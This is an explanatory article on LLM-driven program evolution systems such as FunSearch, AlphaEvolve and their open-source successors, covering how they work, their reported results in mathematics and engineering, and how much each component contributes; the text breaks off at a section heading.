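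The user writes the evaluator and a skeleton, which is a program with one function left for the search to improve. The cap set skeleton is a greedy algorithm that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the vector with the highest priority among those that keep the set valid. The search improves the function that assigns the priorities, which at first gives every vector the same value. Because the skeleton checks each addition, even a poor priority function produces a valid cap set, though a small one. A skeleton can rule out good programs, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that it improved results overall, because the LLM no longer had to rewrite known parts of the program and risk an error in each.

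To build a prompt, FunSearch draws two earlier priority functions from the program database, sorts them by score and names them version 0 and version 1. It then adds the header of version 2, and the LLM writes the body. The functions appear in rising order of quality, and the LLM continues the sequence without being asked to do better. Two examples gave better results than one, and more than two added little.

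The LLM was Codey, a Google model for code, and its weights stayed fixed. The team chose a fast model over a better one because a run draws on the order of a million samples. Typically 15 samplers wrote programs while 150 ordinary processors ran them. The evaluator discards every program that exceeds its time or memory limits or returns an invalid result. It averages each remaining program's scores over several inputs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubt that the LLM uses much knowledge of the problem and regard it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional interesting idea.

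### One mutation by hand

Bin packing, another of FunSearch's problems, is small enough to follow on paper. Items arrive one at a time, and the program must put each into a bin of capacity 100 with no information about later items. The skeleton finds the bins with enough room, calls the evolved function to get each one's priority, and puts the item in the bin with the highest. If several bins tie, it uses the earliest, and if no bin has room, it opens a new one. The score is minus the number of bins used.

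Suppose the parent function returns 0 for every bin. All bins then tie, so each item goes into the earliest bin with room for it. The LLM edits the function's single line to return minus the bin's free space, which sends each item to the fullest bin with room for it. The evaluator runs both programs on the items 50, 70, 30 and 50.

| Item | Parent: earliest bin that fits | Child: fullest bin that fits |
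|---|---|---|
| 50 | Opens bin 1, 50 left | Opens bin 1, 50 left |
| 70 | Opens bin 2, 30 left | Opens bin 2, 30 left |
| 30 | Bin 1, 20 left | Bin 2, 0 left |
| 50 | Opens bin 3, 50 left | Bin 1, 0 left |
| Score | −3 | −2 |

The items add up to 200, so no program can use fewer than two bins. Under a rule that keeps the better of two programs, the child replaces its parent. The parent is a standard method called first fit, and the child is another called best fit, which is where FunSearch started.

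One list of items is a poor evaluator, however. The ranking of the two programs reverses on the items 50, 60, 30, 40 and 20. The parent puts the 30 into bin 1. The 40 then fills bin 2 exactly and the 20 fills bin 1, so the parent needs two bins. The child puts the 30 into bin 2, which leaves a gap of 10, and the 40 leaves another gap of 10 in bin 1. The 20 fits neither gap, so the child needs a third bin. Both programs average −2.5 over the two lists. FunSearch therefore scores a bin-packing program on a set of generated lists.

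### Islands and clusters

A search that always builds on its best program soon fills its database with near-copies of that program. To prevent this, FunSearch uses an island model. Each island starts with a copy of the user's program and evolves separately, and both examples in a prompt come from the same island. Every four hours, to abandon dead ends, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, then restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

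Inside an island, FunSearch groups programs by signature, the list of their scores on the separate inputs. The two bin-packing programs have the signatures (−3, −2) and (−2, −3). Their averages are equal, yet they belong to different clusters, and a later prompt can show the LLM both and so invite a combination. To pick an example, FunSearch first chooses a cluster *i* with probability

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σ exp(s / T), where the sum runs over all clusters.

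Here sᵢ is the cluster's overall score and T is a temperature that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If two clusters score −2.5 and −3.5, the better one is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at T = 1 and about 55 times as likely at T = 0.25. The temperature falls as an island collects programs and returns to its starting value after a fixed number of them, so each island alternates between sampling widely and concentrating on its best clusters. Within the chosen cluster, shorter programs are more likely to be picked, which adds to the preference for simple recipes.

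### AlphaEvolve's cycle

AlphaEvolve runs the same kind of loop on larger programs. In each cycle, an LLM edits a parent program from the database and the evaluator scores the result. Marked code blocks serve the same purpose as FunSearch's skeleton. The user puts a pair of comments around each passage that the LLM may change, and the rest of the file stays fixed and connects these passages to the evaluator. One file can hold several such blocks, so a run can change parts that depend on one another. In Novikov and colleagues' search for faster matrix multiplication, one chain of 15 mutations altered the optimizer, the starting values, the loss function and the ranges of the settings.

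The prompt contains the parent program, several other programs with their scores, and instructions for writing changes. Users can add equations, code or whole research papers. They can also supply alternative wordings, which the system picks from at random to vary the prompts. An LLM can write part of the instructions too, and AlphaEvolve evolves these in a separate database. Some users need a long time to state the goal well. Georgiev and colleagues usually prepared a mathematical problem within a few hours, whereas the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, spent many months working out the hidden constraints and the scoring that led to valid solutions.

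The LLM outputs a list of edits. Each edit contains an exact copy of the passage to remove and its replacement, so a change to a file of several hundred lines may take only a few lines of output. Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt shows an earlier version with 79.6% accuracy and the current one with 86.2%. In its output, the model describes the network as too small and in need of regularization. Its edits double the number of network blocks from three to six and replace the Adam optimizer with a variant that shrinks weights during training. For very short programs, the user can request a complete rewrite instead.

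The 2025 system used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was faster and generated more ideas per hour, while Gemini 2.0 Pro generated better ones.

Evaluating a candidate can take far more computing time than writing the edit. The user can therefore arrange tests in an evaluation cascade, in which a candidate moves on to a harder test only after doing well on the easier ones. For example, if the full test takes 10 hours, a quick one takes a minute, and 1 in 20 candidates passes the quick test, then testing 1,000 candidates takes about 517 hours instead of 10,000. The evaluator can return several scores at once, and separate LLM calls can grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as simplicity. Novikov and colleagues report that using several scores often improves the result even if the user cares about only one of them. They suggest that programs that excel on different measures tend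 to have different structures and so give the LLM more varied examples.

The program database combines ideas from MAP-Elites and the island model. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), written by users of the system, gives program length and code complexity as examples of the traits that keep the collection diverse. A long program with a mediocre score can therefore survive alongside a short program with a good score, as the tall walkers did in Sodarace.

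Novikov and colleagues contrast the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function | Whole files, in any language |
| Cost of one evaluation | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors or accelerators |
| LLM samples per run | Millions | Thousands |
| Choice of LLM | Small models; larger ones gave no benefit | Stronger models give better results |
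| Content of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, instructions and background material |
| Scores | One | One or several |

A system that needs fewer samples can spend more computing on evaluating each one. A million evaluations at the 20-minute limit would occupy FunSearch's 150 processors for about three months, so its typical evaluation must have been much shorter. AlphaEvolve needs so few samples that it can spend around 100 hours of computing on one candidate. It can therefore work on problems where scoring a candidate requires training a model or running a long simulation.

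### Search mode

An LLM call takes seconds, and in that time an ordinary program can check a huge number of graphs or packings. When scoring is fast, brute force therefore has a large advantage over a loop that waits for an LLM before each candidate. AlphaEvolve can combine LLM proposals with fast search by evolving programs that search for the object instead of programs that build it.

In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, each candidate is a search heuristic with a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds. Its score is the score of the best object it finds in that time. The toy engine that packs circles by random nudges could serve as a starting program. The LLM might add a step that shakes the whole packing when no nudge has helped for a while, or one that moves two neighbouring circles at once. An LLM call takes far more compute than a trial, but the heuristic it produces can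 run millions of trials.

Each heuristic starts from the best object found so far, and AlphaEvolve selects heuristics by how much they improve on that object. Early in a run, the selected heuristics make large gains from a random start, while later ones make fine adjustments to an object that is already close to the best. The final object is often the work of a chain of heuristics, so the last one may not find it again from scratch. The heuristics are also hard to read. Georgiev and colleagues accept this because the object itself can still be inspected, and they used search mode wherever they wanted a good construction and did not need a general or readable method.

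Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction works better for highly symmetric objects and search heuristics work better for irregular ones. AlphaEvolve can also evolve objects and heuristics together, with each heuristic tailored to a particular unfinished object.

### Generalizer mode

A packing of 11 shapes doesn't solve the problem for 12, so in generalizer mode the evolved program takes the problem size as an input and must work for every size. The evaluator runs the program on a range of sizes and combines the results, which makes hard-coding the answer for one size useless.

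Georgiev and colleagues applied this mode to Kakeya sets in finite fields. These sets lie in a grid with *d* coordinates, each running from 0 to *p* − 1 and wrapping around, where *p* is a prime. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the task is to make it as small as possible. The evolved program received *p* and returned a set. Its score was the average size of these sets over many large primes, adjusted for the size of the grid. A program that scores well on all of these primes probably contains a formula, which mathematicians can then try to prove.

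This mode is harder than search mode, and more data did not make it easier. Programs generalized better when the prompt showed AlphaEvolve's earlier solutions only for small sizes, perhaps because the model can infer little more than a simple pattern from a few small cases. Working on related problems in one run, such as the same geometric task with different numbers of points and dimensions, also helped, even when the goal was a good search heuristic.

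Testing a program on many sizes doesn't prove that it works for all sizes. Generalizer mode therefore produces a conjecture in the form of code, which has to be proved separately.

### What the open successors change

Google did not release AlphaEvolve's code. On 20 May 2025, four days after the date on the white paper, *OpenEvolve* (2025) presented an open-source version. It keeps islands and MAP-Elites categories, and users can replace individual rules with their own code. For example, its documentation includes a function that sends the next task to the island with the fewest tasks in progress. Most later systems alter one or two parts of the loop.

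*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), from the company Sakana AI, aims to use fewer samples, in part by changing how it chooses parents. It gives each program a weight w = s · h. The factor s lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the program's score relative to the median, where it equals 0.5. The factor h is 1 / (1 + N), where N is the number of children the program already has. A strong program with s = 0.95 and nine children has a weight of 0.095, while a median program without children has a weight of 0.5 and is about five times as likely to become the next parent.

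ShinkaEvolve also filters proposals before spending time evaluating them. It converts the new code into a list of numbers that roughly represents its content and compares this list with those of existing programs on the island. If the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, an LLM judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. Besides local edits, the system can request a complete rewrite or a combination of two programs. Every few generations, an LLM summarizes what has worked and adds its advice to later prompts.

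A third mechanism decides which of several LLMs writes the next edit. It treats them like slot machines with unknown payouts and balances the model with the best record against models it has rarely tried. The reward for an edit is

exp(max(r − b, 0)) − 1,

where r is the child's score and b is the higher of the scores of its parent and the initial program. An edit that improves nothing earns 0, a gain of 1 earns about 1.72 and a gain of 2 about 6.39. One large improvement therefore counts for nearly twice as much as two half its size, which favours models that make bold changes.

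GEPA works mainly on prompts, although its developers have also tried it on code. Its candidates are the instructions inside an AI system. An LLM reads a record of what that system did, including its reasoning and tool use, describes in words what went wrong, and proposes a better instruction. Unlike a single score, a written diagnosis can suggest what to change. *GEPA* (2025) reports that a handful of such records can bring a large gain, whereas reinforcement learning often needs thousands of trials. GEPA keeps a Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on every measure, and combines lessons from them.

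CodeEvolve combines an island model with a version of MAP-Elites and a weighted mix of LLMs. It also merges ideas from several programs, evolves its prompts and refines promising lines of descent in depth (*CodeEvolve*, 2025). *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes DeltaEvolve as modeling the differences in meaning between candidates.

EvoX, Liu and colleagues' own system, changes its search strategy during a run. The strategy determines which parent programs to use, which other programs to show the LLM, and whether to ask it for a small refinement, a new structure or any kind of change. Some tasks need mostly small refinements, while others stall until the approach changes. In one task, placing AI models on graphics processors, improving a simple load-balancing rule soon stopped helping, and the program had to treat the task as bin packing.

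EvoX therefore runs a second loop around the first. It uses one strategy for a window of W evaluations and then measures the gain Δ in the best score. If Δ is below a threshold, an LLM writes a new strategy. Its prompt contains a successful earlier strategy, along with statistics on the current programs, such as the spread of their scores and how long the run has gone without a gain. EvoX rates each strategy by

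J = Δ · log(1 + s) / √W,

where s is the best score at the start of the window. The same gain counts for more when it starts from a higher score, because late gains are usually harder. The formula needs scores above −1, so a score like the minus number of bins used above would need shifting first. The population survives every change of strategy, and EvoX keeps the old strategy if the LLM fails to write a valid new one.

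| System | Part of the loop that differs most | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | Access | Offers an open version of the AlphaEvolve design with replaceable rules |
| ShinkaEvolve | Choice of parents, edits and models | Favours neglected parents, rejects near-copies, learns which LLM helps |
| GEPA | Feedback | Uses written diagnoses of failures to improve prompts |
| CodeEvolve | Database and recombination | Joins islands, MAP-Elites and prompts with several programs |
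| DeltaEvolve | Representation of past attempts | Models how candidates differ in meaning |
| EvoX | Search strategy | Lets an LLM rewrite the strategy when progress stalls |

All six keep the LLM's weights fixed, as FunSearch did. ThetaEvolve, another successor, trains the LLM with reinforcement learning, which is close to ELM's original plan of training the model on its own successful changes.

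It is harder to establish whether these changes help, since each system's own developers run most of the comparisons. *CodeEvolve* reports better results than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets, and Liu and colleagues report that EvoX beat OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on 96% of their mathematics and systems tasks. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) are an exception. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, they recorded 121 runs of four open systems that other groups had built. Comparisons with AlphaEvolve have to rely on its published scores. For packing 26 circles, Liu and colleagues list 2.636 for EvoX and 2.635 for AlphaEvolve, but the AlphaEvolve white paper gives 2.6358, which also rounds to 2.636.

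## What has program evolution discovered?

Anyone can check some of the results of program evolution in seconds, but for others the only evidence is one company's report. A packing or a set of vectors is a finite object, so a short program can confirm that it obeys the rules and recompute its score. A scheduling rule has to work on future jobs, so the evidence for it comes from tests and measurements that often only the owner of the machines can carry out.

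### Cap sets and bin packing

FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Any two different vectors lie on a line with exactly one third vector, so a program can check the set by going through its 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third vector is never in the set. The size of the largest cap set in *n* dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ, where C is a constant whose exact value is unknown. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used the construction of 237,984 vectors mentioned earlier to raise the proven lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2202.

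On random lists of 5,000 items for bin packing, best fit used 3.98% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and an evolved rule used 0.68% more. The evolved rule puts an item into the fullest bin only if almost no gap would remain, and otherwise tends to choose a bin that will still have useful space. In the second worked example above, best fit lost because it left two gaps of 10 that the last item could not fill, a mistake the evolved rule avoids. No finite check can show that it is the best rule, and its advantage depends on the mix of item sizes.

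### Forty-eight multiplications for 4×4 matrices

The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers, two for each entry of the result. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough. His method multiplies sums of entries and then combines the products so that the unwanted terms cancel. For example, it computes the top-right entry of the result as

(a₁₁ + a₁₂) · b₂₂ + a₁₁ · (b₁₂ − b₂₂).

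The two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel and leave a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, as required. This entry still takes two multiplications, but the method reuses both products in other entries.

The entries can also be blocks of a larger matrix. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so Strassen's method needs seven block products of seven multiplications each. The total is 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the standard method.

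To look for shorter algorithms, researchers write the problem as a tensor, here a three-dimensional table T of zeros and ones. For 4×4 matrices, each of its three sides has length 16, one position for each entry of A, of B and of the result. A cell contains 1 if that entry of A times that entry of B belongs in that entry of the result. Each multiplication in an algorithm corresponds to three lists of coefficients. The list x gives the combination of A's entries to use, y gives the combination of B's entries, and z gives the places where the product goes. An algorithm with r multiplications is correct if every cell satisfies

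T(i, j, k) = Σₛ xₛ(i) · yₛ(j) · zₛ(k), with s running from 1 to r.

The smallest r that works is the *rank* of the tensor. For r = 48 there are 4,096 equations in 2,304 unknowns, and no general method solves such systems efficiently. Mathematicians don't know the rank even for 3×3 matrices, where the best known algorithm takes 23 multiplications. For 4×4 matrices, nobody had found a decomposition with fewer than Strassen's 49 terms or proved that none existed. In 2022 AlphaTensor, DeepMind's specialized system, reached 47, but only for arithmetic modulo 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0.

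AlphaEvolve evolved a program that starts from random coefficients and adjusts them by gradient descent until the sum matches the table. The evaluator scored each program by the fewest terms it needed at several matrix sizes and by the share of random starts that reached that number. It also rounded every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer, so that a match would be exact. Novikov and colleagues report a decomposition for 4×4 matrices with 48 terms and complex coefficients. They also improved the best known counts for 13 other sizes. For example, the count fell from 66 to 63 for a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 matrix, and from 93 to 90 for 4×5 times 5×6. For 3×3 and 5×5 matrices, AlphaEvolve only tied the record.

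Saving one multiplication in 49 matters mainly because the saving compounds when the method is applied recursively. If a program multiplies two 4,096×4,096 matrices by splitting them into a 4×4 grid of blocks, six times over, it needs 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, about 12% fewer, not counting additions.

The white paper presents AlphaEvolve as the first method to find a 48-multiplication algorithm for 4×4 complex matrices, but that claim is doubtful. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) credit Igor Kaporin with a similar result, published in a journal in November 2024, half a year before the white paper.

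If the entries are ordinary numbers, even fewer multiplications had been enough for years. Rosowski (2019), in *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm*, gives the formula n(lm + l + m − 1)/2 for an l×n matrix times an n×m matrix when n is even, which comes to 46 for two 4×4 matrices. Older algorithms had the same count but needed divisions by 2. These methods multiply sums that mix entries of both matrices, such as (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁), and they work only if b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂. Numbers satisfy this, but matrix blocks generally do not, so nobody can apply the 46-multiplication method recursively to blocks. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge such algorithms in a footnote. Rosowski also found a related family that does work recursively, with the help of transposed blocks, but his example for 14×14 matrices has an exponent of about 2.8125, slightly worse than Strassen's 2.807. (The exponent says how fast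 the work grows with matrix size. For the 48-multiplication algorithm it is about 2.792.)

Dumas and colleagues later removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's 48-term algorithm, so it now works with rational coefficients in any number system that allows division by 2. Multiplying A on the right by an invertible matrix V and B on the left by V⁻¹ leaves the product A·B unchanged, because V and V⁻¹ cancel. Changes of this sort turn one 48-term algorithm into another, and Dumas and colleagues searched for one that eliminated the complex numbers. They did the same for the 63-multiplication algorithm.

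A year later the same three mathematicians improved its accuracy, since fast algorithms tend to accumulate rounding errors. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026), the error bound grows like n^2.335, compared with n^2.628 for their earlier version and n^2.772 for Strassen's method. In tests on random matrices the new variant was almost always the most accurate. The ranking of the bounds depends on how one measures the size of the input matrices. By the measure most researchers use, the largest entry, Strassen's method still has the best bound.

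| Multiplications for 4×4 | Source | Where it works | Recursive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Usual method | Everywhere | Yes |
| 49 | Strassen's method, applied twice | Everywhere | Yes |
| 47 | AlphaTensor | Arithmetic modulo 2 | Yes |
| 48 | AlphaEvolve | Complex numbers | Yes |
| 48 | Dumas and colleagues | Wherever division by 2 is possible | Yes |
| 46 | Rosowski's formula | Entries with a·b = b·a | No |

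### Constructions across mathematics

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems where the goal is to find a good construction. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%, mostly by small margins. They published the constructions, so others can recompute the scores.

| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
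| Spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Outer edge of a hexagon packed with smaller hexagons (shorter is better) | 4.000 | 3.942 |
| Upper bound in an autocorrelation problem (lower is better) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 |
| Upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 |

The autocorrelation problem asks for the largest constant C for which an inequality holds for every non-negative function. AlphaEvolve searches for functions that violate the inequality at some value of C, since a single one proves that the true constant is below that value. Proving a lower bound requires showing that the inequality holds for all non-negative functions. Computational methods can do this too, but the best lower bound, from earlier work by other mathematicians, was 1.28, which leaves a wide gap between the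 lower and upper bounds.

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, extended the experiment to 67 problems and published the failures too. AlphaEvolve found the best known solution for most of them, improved on it for several and fell short on others, some of which the team had tried only briefly. They found that it works best when small changes to a candidate gradually improve a smooth score. It did badly, for instance, on Nikodym sets in two dimensions. A set of points in a *q* × *q* grid is a Nikodym set if every point of the grid has a line through it whose other points are all in the set. Mathematicians already knew of such sets that leave out about *q*^1.5 points when *q* is the square of a prime. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out a multiple of *q* log *q*. At *q* = 10,201, *q*^1.5 is about 1,030,000 and *q* log *q* is about 94,000.

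Later users ran into similar limits. *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to count ways of dividing certain ordered structures into chains. The search ran out of computing capacity beyond small cases, and an earlier paper had better bounds for one of the two families of structures. The mathematicians had mainly wanted to learn from the algorithms AlphaEvolve produced.

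### From a program to a formal proof

The finite-field Kakeya sets described above show how far an evolved program can travel. In three dimensions, the best known construction had about p³/4 + 7p²/8 points, with an error term that grows no faster than p. AlphaEvolve found several new ones in generalizer mode. One of them has exactly

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5 this is 53 of the grid's 125 points, and for p = 13 it is 697 of 2,197.

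Generalizer mode leaves the proof to a separate step, so Georgiev and colleagues gave the programs to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, and asked it to find and prove a formula for the size of each set. They compared each formula with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case they also used AlphaProof, another Google system, to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This worked only because the argument was elementary and Lean's mathematical library already contained everything the proof needed.

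The process did not fully work in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, which AlphaProof could not handle, and the set had no exact size formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand. They also noticed that, after a change of variables, the construction matched the known one exactly outside a three-dimensional part of the grid, although they had not given AlphaEvolve the relevant paper. In three, four and five dimensions, the two leading terms of the formula match the earlier work, so the improvements are in lower-order terms, which the earlier paper had not tried to optimize.

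For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a construction using complicated surfaces that Deep Think could not analyse well. The mathematicians on the team replaced these with simpler ones, added some ideas from probability, and obtained a better construction than both AlphaEvolve's and the best one in the literature. Tao wrote a separate paper on the new construction.

### How one object can support a general theorem

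In theoretical computer science, a finite object can settle a question about inputs of every size. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, applied this idea to MAX-4-CUT, the task of dividing the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm for it, and researchers instead ask how close to the best an efficient algorithm can get.

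Nagda and colleagues used a *gadget*, a recipe that turns each small piece of a problem already known to be hard into a small piece of MAX-4-CUT. A good gadget transfers the hardness with little loss, and an existing proof then extends the result to all networks. AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 nodes, in which some links weigh up to 1,429 times as much as others. With it, they proved that getting within a factor of 0.987 of the best division is NP-hard. The previous result was 0.9883, and a lower number is stronger because it rules out more algorithms.

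Checking a gadget this large takes a lot of computing, so AlphaEvolve also evolved a checker that ran 10,000 times faster. Letting the search write its own checker is risky, so Nagda and colleagues verified the final gadgets with the original brute-force method. In a second project, they found Ramanujan graphs, a special kind of network, with unusually large cuts on up to 163 nodes. Earlier computer searches had reached 10 nodes.

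Ramsey numbers need no such translation. The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest *n* for which every network of *n* points contains either *r* points that are all linked to one another or *s* points with no links among them. Five points in a ring, each linked only to its two neighbors, contain neither three mutually linked points nor three with no links among them, so R(3, 3) is greater than 5. Any network of *n* points that avoids both patterns proves that the Ramsey number is greater than *n*, and a program can check the network directly.

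In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2026), AlphaEvolve evolved algorithms that search for the networks used to prove lower bounds for Ramsey numbers. Counting only the points of a valid network would give the search little guidance, so the score includes a bonus for another network that is not yet valid, and the bonus rises as that network's violations fall. In a May 2026 summary, Novikov and colleagues list improved Ramsey lower bounds among AlphaEvolve's results. Open systems have had some success on related problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on OpenEvolve to search for tables of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible but no forbidden all-ones block.

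### Circle-packing records

AlphaEvolve's 26-circle packing made a hobbyists' puzzle a common test for program evolution. Packomania, a website that Eckard Specht has run since 1998, lists the best known packing for each number of circles. Packings are easy to verify from their coordinates, so the site is a good reference for judging new results.

| Circles | Previous record | New value | Found by |
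|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 2.685350 | 2.685979 | Cognizant |
| 101 | 5.163845 | 5.289154 | Sander |
| 102 | 5.055187 | 5.318238 | Sander |
| 106 | 5.151736 | 5.429079 | Sander |
| 114 | 5.336683 | 5.624188 | Sander |

Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) reports that a coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude model beat the 27-circle packing record, which had stood since 2011, by 0.023%. The old packing had two equal circles on either side of a diagonal, and the new one has a single larger circle on the diagonal. Packomania accepted the new packing. The agent matched the best known value for 26 circles and fell short of the records for larger numbers of circles.

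The larger gains are less impressive than they look. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports ten records for between 101 and 114 circles, each 2.4% to 5.4% above the old value, from a run that cost less than $28. Packomania accepted all ten. However, the old records for 102 and 106 circles were lower than the old record for 101. Adding tiny circles to the gaps in the 101-circle packing would have beaten them, so nobody can have searched these entries very hard. Sander's starting program, a simple solver that the LLM had not yet changed, already beat all ten old records. On 26 and 32 circles, where many groups have competed, his system came very close to the records but did not improve them.

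### Engineering results

Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems since before the 2025 white paper. One early task was to find a rule for deciding which machine in a data centre should receive each new job. Some machines run out of memory while their processors are idle, or the reverse, which wastes capacity. The team scored candidate rules in a simulator with past workloads, then tested the best one on recent workloads that had not been used in the search. Google introduced the rule across its data centres and reported that it recovers 0.7% of their computing capacity on average.

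AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit of Google's machine-learning chip, the TPU, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit works without them. Standard design software independently caught the same improvement at a later stage, so the benefit was that engineers got it earlier. The white paper does not report how much the change saved. The May 2026 summary makes a stronger claim, quoting Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean on a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that is now part of the next chip, but it gives no measurement either.

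| Task | Reported result | Who reports it, and how anyone checked |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling in data centres | 0.7% of capacity recovered | Google, from measurements after deployment |
| Attention routine used in LLMs | 32% faster | Google; experts confirmed that the output is correct |
| Computing on encrypted data (TFHE bootstrapping) | 10 ms cut to 4 ms | Google and university researchers, on Google's chips |
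| Spanner, Google's database | 20% less write amplification | Google |
| Power-grid planning | Feasible solutions up from 14% to over 88% | Google |
| DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants | Google; a director of PacBio, which makes the sequencers, endorses it |
| Delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient | Google, about a customer |

Write amplification is the amount of data a database writes to storage for each unit a user asked it to save. The power-grid figure measures how often the generator settings proposed by a neural network satisfy the grid's physical limits. It does not compare the network with conventional planning software. The summary doesn't describe the tests behind the Spanner, power-grid and sequencing figures, so these figures are weaker evidence than the scheduling result, for which the white paper explains the simulator, the held-out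 test and the check after deployment.

Some engineering and scientific software can be compared on public benchmarks. Aygün and colleagues (preprint 2025, *Nature* 2026) described a Google system that replaces evolution with tree search. Each program is a node in the tree, and the system repeatedly picks one for an LLM to rewrite, balancing high scores against branches it has rarely tried. They reported 40 new methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-designed methods on a public leaderboard. Another 14 programs forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses.

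### What the solutions look like

Many of the solutions combine ideas that specialists already knew. Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but were missed because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to find. They doubt that it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new insight. The packing programs are examples of such combinations. Sander's LLM suggested starting from a hexagonal grid and perturbing a good packing that had stopped improving, both familiar techniques. Cognizant's agent fixed the centres of the circles and then calculated the largest possible radii exactly. Its developers say the agent rebuilt this approach from what the model already knew.

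Some solutions are short enough for people to read and learn from. The data-centre rule is five lines of arithmetic. For each machine it computes c, the share of the free processors that the job would use, and m, the share of the free memory, and it picks the machine with the highest value of

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

For a job that needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory, a machine with 20 processors and 40 GB free has c = m = 0.1 and scores −2.2. A machine with 4 processors and 40 GB free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and scores −5.8. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two penalize an imbalance between c and m, which would leave the second machine with free memory but too few processors to use it. Google preferred this rule to a neural network partly because engineers can read it, predict what it will do and fix it.

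The changes to the encryption code are also readable. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, the biggest gain came from deleting a conversion between number formats, because the existing format covered every value that could occur. This cut the time for one step from about 6.3 to 3.5 milliseconds. Other gains came from loading shared parameters once for several passes of a loop and from splitting a large block of data in two. However, nobody has proved that the new code always gives the same answer as the old. The team relied on random tests and human review, and describes proving equivalence automatically as an unsolved research problem.

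The mathematical results are often harder to understand. Search heuristics are hard to read, and it is hard to see why the 19-node gadget, with its odd weights, works. This matters less than it would in engineering. Nagda and colleagues could verify their gadget by brute force without understanding the program that found it, whereas the engineers who run the encryption code depend on the evolved program itself.

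## How much of the gain comes from the search, the model and the user?

A good score from a program-evolution run has three possible sources. The search engine kept promising programs and built on them, the LLM wrote those programs, and a person chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and often added hints. To find out how much each contributed, researchers change one and hold the others fixed. In neural architecture search, they replaced the search method with random search, which did surprisingly close to as well as many of the elaborate methods.

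### AlphaEvolve with parts removed

Novikov and colleagues ran such a test, called an ablation, on AlphaEvolve. They switched off one component at a time and averaged three runs with different random seeds. The tasks were finding faster matrix multiplication algorithms and the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

| Component removed | What the system did instead | Tasks |
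|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the LLM the same starting program every time | Both |
| Context | Added no background on the problem to the prompt | Both |
| LLM-written instructions | Stopped evolving the prompt's instructions | Matrix multiplication |
| Editing of the whole file | Let the LLM change only the loss function | Matrix multiplication |
| Mixture of LLMs | Used one small LLM | Matrix multiplication |

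Removing any of the tested components made AlphaEvolve's results worse. These components cover the search, the model and the user, since the user supplies the context and the mixture of LLMs belongs to the model. However, the white paper shows the results only as curves, for two tasks that AlphaEvolve's developers picked, so it is hard to rank the components by how much they contribute.

The version without evolution is also a weak baseline, because its LLM is never given a program better than the starting one. The gap is therefore evidence that giving the LLM improved programs helps, but not that islands, MAP-Elites categories or a careful choice of parents help.

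### Elaborate engines against plain sampling

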